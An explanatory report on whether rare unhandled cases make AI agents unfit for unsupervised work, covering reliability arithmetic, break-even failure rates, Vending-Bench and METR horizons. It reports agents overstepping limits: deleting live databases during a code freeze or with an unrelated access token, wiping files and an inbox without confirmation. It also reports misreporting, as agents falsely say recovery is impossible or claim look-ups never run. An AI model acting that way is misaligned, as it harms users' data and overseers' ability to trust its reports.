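# Can one unhandled edge case make an AI agent unusable?

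## What are agents, edge cases and reliability?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Businesses use agents to write software, look things up and deal with customers. An agent can do well on ordinary cases and still be unfit to work alone, because it occasionally meets a case it cannot handle, and the harm it does then may outweigh the benefit of handling the ordinary ones. Engineers of aircraft, nuclear plants and driverless cars have worked on the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

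### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance and the model fills in the content of each. In an agent, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Anthropic says most agents are just models using tools in a loop. Agents suit tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance, which also means nobody can list everything that may go wrong.

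A language model by itself only produces text. Other software, commonly called the harness, has to turn that text into actions. The harness gives the model its tools, runs the loop, and checks or limits what the model does. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* adds memory, meaning that the harness also stores what happened earlier and feeds it back to the model. People still use the term loosely. Practitioners' confusion over "harness" and "scaffold" prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, treats the two words as synonyms.

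A failure can start in the harness as easily as in the model. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, argues for judging the two together. Liu cites an early demonstration in which developers put the old model GPT-3.5 into a loop that let it revise its work, which raised its score on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1% without changing the model. Liu also distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, databases and websites in which the agent acts. For example, the harness includes the code that decides whether an agent may write to a shop's order database, but the database itself is part of the environment.

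### One refund, step by step

Refunds are a good example because companies now use agents to process them. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division announced new features for its customer-service agents on November 30, 2026.

Suppose a customer writes that her new tablet has a cracked screen and asks for a refund. The harness passes the model her message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model requests her order record, and the harness retrieves it. The model then checks when she bought the tablet, what she paid and how she paid against the refund policy. If the policy allows a refund, the model requests one, specifying the amount and the account, and the money is sent. The model then writes to tell the customer. Anthropic's guide to testing outlines a check for much the same task, in which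 the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

Now suppose she paid for the tablet in two currencies, part in euros by card and the rest in dollars from a gift balance. The look-up and policy check both work, but the refund tool accepts only one amount in one currency, so no single request can be correct. The agent might stop and ask a person. It might convert everything into euros at today's rate and refund the wrong sum. Or it might refund the card payment, omit the gift balance, and tell the customer that she has all her money back. The same unusual order can lead to very different failures, though the first outcome is arguably not a failure at all.

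An unusual case can arise at any of the steps, and recent test sets for agents include examples at most of them. The support tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) include two similar customer accounts that an agent could confuse at the look-up, a request for a goodwill credit that no tool can issue, and a reply that the messaging system refuses to deliver. The policy check goes wrong in a transcript from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within such rules. A simulated customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and get the refund on his credit card. He had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in his profile. The agent had opened the order record, which showed the gift card payment, but still offered to refund his Mastercard. Such mistakes are common enough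 that *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated customers, has a category of agent failure for wrong payment methods and amounts, which covers refunds to the wrong destination.

### Edge cases and the tail

The term "edge case" comes from engineering, where it means a problem that arises at an extreme of a system's operation. People who work on driverless cars use it more loosely for anything rare or unusual. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman draws on about thirty years of work on the safety of such cars and proposes that it mean anything the training data lacks or contains too little of. On this view, an edge case need not be rare in the world. Construction workers' bright vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away from construction zones during training.

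Koopman's definition is useful because it depends on the system's experience rather than a bystander's sense of what is normal. But it also implies, awkwardly, that any mistake the car makes shows it has met an edge case, unless the equipment is faulty. Koopman accepts this, but it makes "edge cases cause failures" true by definition. Agents sometimes fail on kinds of requests they have handled many times, and it helps to distinguish those failures from the rest. This report therefore defines an edge case for an agent as a rare or unusual situation that its developers did not build, train or test it to handle.

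Some edge cases involve something entirely new. Others fall between familiar things, as a damp road falls between the dry and wet roads in a car's training data. The most troublesome are probably new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a person. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A car may have encountered thousands of signs, poles and people and still get this wrong. The order in two currencies is also a new combination, since euros, dollars, cards and gift balances are all routine but it is unusual for one refund to involve all of them.

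Because things combine in so many ways, there are many rare cases. Statisticians call these the tail, meaning situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of what an agent encounters. Suppose there are 2,000 kinds of odd refund request, and each turns up once in 100,000 requests. Together they make up 2% of all requests. If the developers train or test the agent on 10,000 past requests, each kind has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing even once, so the sample will lack about 1,800 of the 2,000 kinds. Koopman compares this to studying the lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample sounds large, but it would almost certainly not include a grand prize, which is the reason people play.

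How unusual a case is doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A customer who writes her complaint in rhyme is unusual, but the worst likely result is a stiff reply. A refund to the wrong person does harm even if the request was ordinary. Koopman complains that companies call embarrassing incidents edge cases as if rarity made them unimportant. He argues that safety requires handling rare events with severe consequences. Because "getting lucky doesn't scale," he also counts a dangerous event against the system even when it happens to hurt nobody.

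### Counting in nines

Engineers often describe a system's reliability by counting the nines in its success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks has one nine, and one that succeeds on 99.9% has three.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | two | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | three | 1 | 1,000 |
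| 99.99% | four | 0.1 | 100 |
| 99.999% | five | 0.01 | 10 |

The percentages in the lower rows look almost alike, but a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would see ten failures a day at two nines, one a day at three, and about one every 100 days at five. Each extra nine removes 90% of the remaining failures, though it may not take the same amount of work as the one before. Aviation aims for much higher reliability than the last row of the table. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target covers only catastrophes and is measured per hour, not per task, so it does not translate directly into a standard for refunds.

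An agent's success rate also depends on the mix of tasks it is given. If one in 1,000 of a shop's orders involves two currencies, an agent that mishandles all of those orders and no others has a success rate of 99.9%. For the customers who paid in two currencies, the rate is zero. If the shop starts selling abroad and such orders rise to one in 50, the same agent's overall success rate drops to 98%.

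Engineers classically define reliability as the chance that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This definition fits agents poorly because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, it presupposes agreement on what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run in. An agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route, people can ask it for nearly anything, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues instead assess how dependably an agent behaves: whether it repeats its successes, withstands small changes, signals when it is likely to fail, and limits the harm when it does. They measure these qualities with twelve metrics and treat them as separate from capability. Capability is how hard a task the agent can do at all, and testers usually measure it by average success rate.

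### What one success rate leaves out

A shop can use its agent's success rate to work out how often the agent fails, but it also needs to know how bad the failures are and whether anyone notices them in time.

On severity, Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each successful on 80% of its tasks. One of them sometimes misnames a folder or puts a document in the wrong place, and a person fixes it in seconds. The other has twice deleted documents from a shared drive for good. Their scores are equal, and nobody would choose between them by tossing a coin. To capture the difference the researchers borrow a standard formula from risk analysis:

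risk = (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

By this measure, an agent with more nines can be worse. Suppose one refund agent fails ten times in 1,000 and each failure costs the shop $5, while another fails once in 1,000 at a cost of $5,000. The second agent has one more nine, but its failures cost $5,000 per 1,000 refunds, compared with $50 for the first. Even the formula can hide how severe individual failures are, since one ruinous loss and a thousand small ones can have the same average. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it separately.

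It is harder to measure whether anyone notices, partly because people often look first at the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic tells testers to distinguish what the agent wrote from the state of the world afterwards. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the database contains a reservation. Several of the support tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* depend on this distinction. In these tasks, an agent answers wrongly if it tells the customer that the finance department has her request when nobody has sent it, or reports a message as posted after the system refused it.

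*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, gives a plainer example. A customer asks about a return, and the agent says in seven consecutive replies that it is looking up the account or checking the purchase, but it never runs a look-up. Of that model's 1,452 customer-service conversations, 660 contained no tool use. The paper acknowledges that the testing software may have discarded the model's requests, in which case the model was not at fault, but the customer would have seen the same messages either way.

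How soon someone notices a failure matters because it may still be easy to undo on the day it happens. It matters more when the failure repeats. An agent that converts one two-currency order at the wrong rate will quite possibly do the same to the next one, and a shop that finds out at the end of the year has a year's worth of orders to correct. A crash, by contrast, is at least obvious. The best way for a refund agent to fail is probably to stop before the money moves and explain why, which requires it to recognize that something is wrong. Koopman calls the equivalent in cars, knowing when to ask for help, a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not encountered.

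### Assistance and automation

How much reliability matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. In assistance, a person approves the output first, as when a programmer reads an agent's suggested change before accepting it, while in automation the output takes effect directly. Rabanser and colleagues think this difference explains how coding assistants spread so widely while still making mistakes, because a bad suggestion is only an annoyance if someone reads it first. On their account, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable for automation.

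An agent can automate one part of a job and only assist with another. A shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to $100 directly and send larger ones to an employee for approval. Approval moves part of the risk to the employee, who has to be able to see the mistake. In the case of the tablet paid for by gift card, a draft that reads "refund $989.70 to Mastercard" looks sensible to an employee who does not open the order. Employees who open every order catch more mistakes, but they repeat much of the work that the agent was supposed to save them. Unusual cases are also hard for reviewers to catch, because someone who has seen several hundred correct drafts has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

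How much an unhandled edge case matters depends on three questions. Can one failure make an agent unusable even if it handles nearly everything else? If so, how much does that limit deployment, especially the work that companies let agents do without approval? And do better models fix the problem, or can an agent's average performance keep rising while its rare failures barely change?

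## Can one rare failure make a whole agent unusable?

The argument that it can has four premises:

1. Open-ended work contains many rare cases, and nobody can list them all.
2. An agent will mishandle some of them.
3. Some of the cases it mishandles will do severe harm.
4. Nobody, including the agent, can tell beforehand which cases those are.

If all four are true, a company cannot let the agent work alone, even if the agent gets nearly everything right. An employee would have to watch every case to catch the few that matter, which would use up most of the savings.

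Few people would deny that open-ended work includes rare cases, or that agents mishandle some of them. How much harm an agent can do depends on what it is able to change, which is partly the company's choice. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody knows the dangerous cases beforehand. If a shop knew that two-currency orders were the dangerous ones, a programmer could add a rule that sends them to an employee, and the agent could handle the rest alone.

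Even an expert can trust an agent too much because of its good record. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, tested an agent on a test inbox for weeks before she connected it to her real one. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent then lost her original instruction, went ahead without asking for confirmation, and deleted her inbox while she ran to her computer to stop it.

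Some engineers think an agent can spot the cases it should leave alone. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this idea, wants agents to respond first when software breaks and to call a person only when a problem is genuinely new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work for many incidents but eventually to go badly wrong. An agent that cannot repair a fault may try anyway and make it worse. The engineers who step in will then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agent did. This is a prediction, and Hochstein has no example of such an outage yet.

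### The break-even failure rate

Even if all four premises hold, the agent might still be a good bargain. That depends on how often the severe failures come and what they cost. Suppose a success is worth *g* to the company, a bad failure costs it *L*, and the chance of a bad failure on any one task is *p*. The average result per task is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

and this is above zero only if

p < g / (g + L)

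Suppose the shop saves $4 on each refund the agent handles, and a bad failure costs $40,000, perhaps because the agent wipes the order records. Using the agent then pays only if *p* is below 4/40,004, or about 1 in 10,000, which means four nines of reliability. Over 100,000 refunds, an agent that fails badly once in 20,000 would save the shop about $400,000 and lose it $200,000. One that fails badly once in 5,000 would save about the same but lose $800,000, even though it too gets more than 99.9% of refunds right.

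Now suppose the shop can cap the loss at $40, for example by keeping a copy of the records where the agent cannot reach it. The limit becomes 4/44, or 1 in 11, so an agent that succeeds 91% of the time is good enough. A better model would give the same benefit only if it avoided all but about one in 900 of the bad failures.

| Cost of a bad failure | Highest failure rate that pays, at a gain of $4 | Success rate needed |
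|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1 in 11 | 90.9% |
| $400 | 1 in 101 | 99.0% |
| $4,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 99.9% |
| $40,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 99.99% |
| $4,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | 99.9999% |

Ordinary mistakes barely change how rare the severe failure has to be. If the agent also makes small mistakes on 5% of refunds, at $5 each, the highest acceptable rate for the $40,000 failure only falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11,300. Cutting those small mistakes from 5% to 1% would earn the shop an extra 36 cents per refund, while a $40,000 failure once in 5,000 refunds costs it $8 per refund. So an agent's average performance can improve a good deal without making the agent worth using, if the severe failures don't change.

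The formula is crude. It averages over many tasks, which doesn't help a shop that a single $40,000 loss would close. It also compares the agent with doing nothing, when the real alternative is usually an employee, who makes bad mistakes too. If employees make the same $40,000 mistake once in 20,000 refunds, the agent can add roughly 1 in 10,000 to that rate and still break even, for a total of 3 in 20,000. The formula also requires a value for *p*, which nobody knows at the time of the decision.

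### Getting stuck

A failure can disable an agent because the agent never recovers from it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, tell a helper program to stock the machine, and set prices. None of these tasks is hard, and a person who tried them for five hours with no preparation finished with $844.

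The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs. In its worst run it sold nothing at all and finished with $476.

Many of the bad runs began with the same small misunderstanding. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the helper to stock them. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again that afternoon. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model searched for emergency contacts, announced that the business was closing, and then wrote to the FBI about a cybercrime because the $2 charges continued. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead.

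Other models reacted differently to much the same event. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and emailed him every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from thirty days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order, even though the goods had arrived. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing tool calls instead of making them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived, and made some sales.

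Limited memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

An afternoon delivery is hardly an edge case, and derailment was not rare either, since Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a good agent meets something it cannot handle. It is better evidence of what can follow a small error, since the agent lost nothing by trying to stock the machine early but lost the whole business through its reaction.

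The leading models of 2026 seem to no longer have this problem. *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a full year and adds delayed deliveries, suppliers who cheat or go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. It also gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders, so part of the improvement may come from those tools rather than the models. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. However, five runs are too few to reliably detect a breakdown that happens once in a hundred runs.

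Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 averaged by Opus 5. According to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth. The model acted all year as if it might be in a test. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

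Such a model makes less money than it could, but it stays in business. Even the leading models make far less than the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn, a figure reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent can also be unfit for a job without any rare failure. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real online businesses, and all fifteen listed have lost money, from $18 to $503 each. Better handling of edge cases would probably not have helped a shop with no customers.

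### Deleted databases

An agent that destroys something can do far more harm than one that just stops working. The best-known example of 2025 involved Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. In July he was using Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, which means that nothing should change. The agent deleted his live database anyway. It then told him that it had destroyed every version and that he could not roll the database back, but Lemkin wrote in a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked.

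Recovering the data reversed the harm but did not restore Lemkin's trust in the agent. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use it in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

The best-documented case of 2026 has first-hand accounts from both the victim and the company that hosted the data. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what it did:

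1. It found that a credential did not match, and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company, Railway.
2. It needed an access token to do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane's company had created that token to manage web domains.
3. The token turned out to give access to everything in the account, including the power to delete live data.
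4. The agent sent one command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and within nine seconds the live database was gone, together with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

The next morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

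Crane also published an explanation that the agent wrote when he asked for one. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Because a model composes such an explanation after the event, it is weak evidence of what led to the command. The circumstances are more informative. Mismatched credentials are routine, developers often leave tokens in files, and the interface did what it would have done for any valid token. The trouble came from the combination of these circumstances, as with Koopman's person holding a stop sign.

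In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and reports that the company recovered all the data. Railway also keeps additional backups offsite in case of disaster. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that already existed and concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Crane feared permanent loss, but the result was a few days of disruption, which is still serious for a small company.

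Later incidents have mostly ended the same way. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox, a file-storage service, had kept old versions where Claude could not reach them. Renumbering pages is an ordinary request, so this looks more like an unpredictable failure on a common task than an edge case.

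Cross also describes a September incident that better fits the definition of an edge case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had instructions to change only a test copy of a project, but deleted about 48,000 of the real files. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead into another. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the story as an allegation.

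Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. Of these cases, it is the closest to a permanent loss, but also the least certain.

There is therefore less evidence of irreversible harm than the headlines suggest. Lemkin, Crane and Baude all had their data recovered. But Lemkin's agent had told him recovery was impossible, and Crane waited more than thirty hours to learn whether Railway could restore his data. These still count as severe failures under Koopman's principle that a lucky escape counts against the system. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, however. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but that count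 means little without the number of tasks agents completed over the same period.

### One flaw in every copy

When an employee makes a terrible mistake, the employer learns mostly about that employee. But copies of an agent run the same model, usually in the same harness, so they all share the same flaws. Their outputs vary somewhat from run to run, but if one copy fails in a situation, many others probably will too.

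This can make it reasonable to withdraw every copy after a single failure. Suppose that after a shop tests its refund agent, there is still a 5% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw. An agent with the flaw causes a $40,000 loss once in 1,000 refunds, and one without it does so once in a million. The average rate, weighted by the chance of each case, is about 1 in 20,000. That is below the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000, so the shop starts using the agent.

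Then a $40,000 failure happens within the first 1,000 refunds. A flawed agent would have at least one such failure in that time with a probability of 63%, and a sound agent with a probability of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is flawed jumps from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.63) / (0.05 × 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 97%

The expected failure rate is now almost ten times the break-even rate. The shop should stop using the agent, and so should every other shop that uses it, even though 999 of the 1,000 refunds may have gone perfectly. If the agent had first handled 10,000 refunds without a bad failure, the shop would have had good reason to think the flaw was absent, and one accident would have changed that belief much less.

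Identical copies of an agent can also fail at the same time. Suppose a card company changes the format of its refund messages overnight, and the agent misreads the new one. If a thousand shops use that agent, they would all start sending wrong refunds the next morning. Human employees would also be confused, but in different ways, and some would call to ask about the change. Buying agents from several companies may help less than it seems to. Backlund and Petersson found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually went wrong over the same delivery date, even though they reacted to it differently.

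After the software accidents of 2025 and 2026, companies treated one customer's accident as a problem for everyone, but they repaired the product rather than withdrawing it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Railway changed its API so that all deletions now wait 48 hours. Both companies changed the software around the model, and Replit's engineers began rolling out their changes over a weekend. A company that can fix that software so quickly has less reason to withdraw the agent. Driverless cars offer clearer examples of withdrawal, as when Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet after one crash in 2023.

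### The comparison with human drivers

Whether any of this should disqualify an agent depends partly on how well people do. Alyssa Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), argued that they set a very high bar. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles of driving. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is

100 million miles × 100 decisions = 10 billion decisions per death

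One fatal decision in 10 billion is a reliability of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. (Vance's post has one nine too many.) Vance compared this with one of the better results for language models at the time, a text generator from the research group Redwood Research that behaved as intended 99.997% of the time. Vance estimated the gap at about five orders of magnitude.

Vance made a similar estimate for service work, which is closer to what companies now want from agents. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, or about 25 billion a year. News stories about an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer appear perhaps once a year. If the press reports one such incident in ten, the rate is about one in 2.5 billion customers. Vance had worked on an AI system for the company's drive-through, where the developers approved every line of dialogue in advance and did not let the language model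 write any text.

Vance presents these as rough estimates, and the figures for AI are now more than four years old. The human figures are less out of date, but it isn't clear that they measure the right thing, because the number of nines depends on what one counts. Drivers have eight nines if we count miles, and nine if we count decisions and assume ten per mile.

A more serious objection from readers was that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Drivers have time to correct most wrong decisions. Suppose a driver makes a real mistake once in 1,000 decisions, or every ten miles. For there to be one death in 10 billion decisions, only one in 10 million of those mistakes can be fatal. With these made-up but plausible numbers, the driver alone has three nines of reliability, and the other seven come from what happens between the mistake and the crash.

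Drivers are responsible for some of what happens in between. One reply pointed out that people slow down when they see something ahead that they don't understand, a skill Sonnet lacked when its goods failed to appear. But much of it comes from elsewhere. Engineers design roads and cars so that a small slip does little harm. One commenter described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident. Surgery used to kill far more patients, and it became safer as surgeons improved their tools, training and procedures. Others added that institutions catch individual errors, and that jobs people could not do reliably would not exist in their present form.

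People may still be more reliable than agents. If a workplace has procedures that make people reliable and an agent cannot use them, people are the safer choice there, as another reader answered. The question for an employer is who does better in the workplace as it is.

In the PocketOS case, Railway had already built a safeguard for people. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the interface for programs, which deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that this interface followed the convention automated scripts rely on, which is to run any valid request. A careless employee could have made the same mistake in the dashboard without losing any data. So part of the gap between people and agents probably comes from workplaces having safeguards against people's errors that they don't yet have for agents.

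### When the strong claim fails

An agent with an unhandled edge case can still be usable when its errors do little harm. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for fairly simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error. His example is an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and picks out interesting items. If it misreads fifty of them, the reader gets a few dull suggestions, and even a complete breakdown loses only one night's work. In the break-even formula, *L* is then no larger than *g*, so an agent that fails almost half the time can be worth running.

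Errors also have to be visible, because small ones add up when nobody notices them. A $40 mistake on each of 1,000 two-currency orders costs the shop $40,000, as much as one ruinous failure.

A reversible error can be tolerable even when it looks catastrophic, as Baude's case shows. But a backup limits the loss only if the agent cannot delete it and someone knows it exists. Lemkin could have believed his agent's claim that the data was gone. Recovery also takes time, and the rental firms needed their bookings on Saturday morning.

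These exceptions cover a lot of useful work, including most drafting, research and programming that a person checks. They do not cover actions that take effect outside the company's own systems. For example, a shop can restore its order records but cannot unsend an email that reveals one customer's address to another. The only way to limit the loss from such actions is to stop the agent before it acts, which requires someone to recognize the dangerous case in time.

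## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

The break-even formula assumed one chance of error per refund. But most of the work companies want from agents takes many steps, and an agent that rarely errs on any one step can still fail most long tasks. How fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on whether its errors are independent and whether it can correct them.

### Multiplying the steps

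Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all *n* steps right is

success = pⁿ

The tablet refund has about five steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 95% of such refunds. At the same rate, it would complete only 37% of tasks with 100 steps. To complete 99% of those longer tasks, it would need a per-step success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%.

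| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *n*. The length at which the success rate falls to *s* is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

People have drawn opposite lessons from this arithmetic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, a small improvement per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can handle. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step would look like almost no progress on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take on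 tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions is quite true of real agents.

If some steps are harder than others, a single hard step can cause most of the failures. Suppose an agent has a 99.99% chance of getting each of 99 steps right, but only a 60% chance on the one remaining step. It completes 59% of its tasks, and perfecting the other 99 steps would add less than one percentage point.

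If errors cluster, the formula can far underestimate the success rate. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no errors on the other 99. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of hundred-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts.

Recovering from errors also helps an agent finish long tasks. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them leaves a lasting error on only 0.1% of steps, and completes about 90% of hundred-step tasks. But an agent can react to a small error by making larger ones, as Sonnet did with its vending machine, and then the formula overestimates its success rate.

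### How METR estimates a time horizon

Few real tasks divide cleanly into countable steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. Another takes about an hour and involves writing a program to convert data between two formats, whose rules the programmer must work out from examples. A few take a whole working day or more.

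The estimate has four stages:

1. People with relevant expertise try each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable timing, a researcher estimates one.
2. The agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study), and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results: success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer.
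4. The value of *h* is the 50% time horizon. For 80%, the same curve gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes by this method. The models in the study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Horizons have since grown quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

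These figures are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, and that agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately. The human times also describe someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors repairing METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it.

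### A half-life for agents

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but offers no reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human work. Statisticians who study survival call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay, so the 50% horizon is a half-life:

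S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the same compounding formula as before, with minutes in place of steps. So an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon at any other success rate follows. For 80%, set 2^(−t/T50) equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

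T80 = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T50

A quick check is that 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512, so three stretches at 80% make about one at 50%. For 99%, the same calculation gives

T99 = T50 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ T50 / 69

and each further nine divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord compared the prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which is within the margin of error of the predicted 0.32. Across all the models, Ord judged that the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

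The constant-hazard curve did not fit people. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard rate they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that combining people of different abilities in one graph would produce a similar shape.

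### A hazard rate that falls

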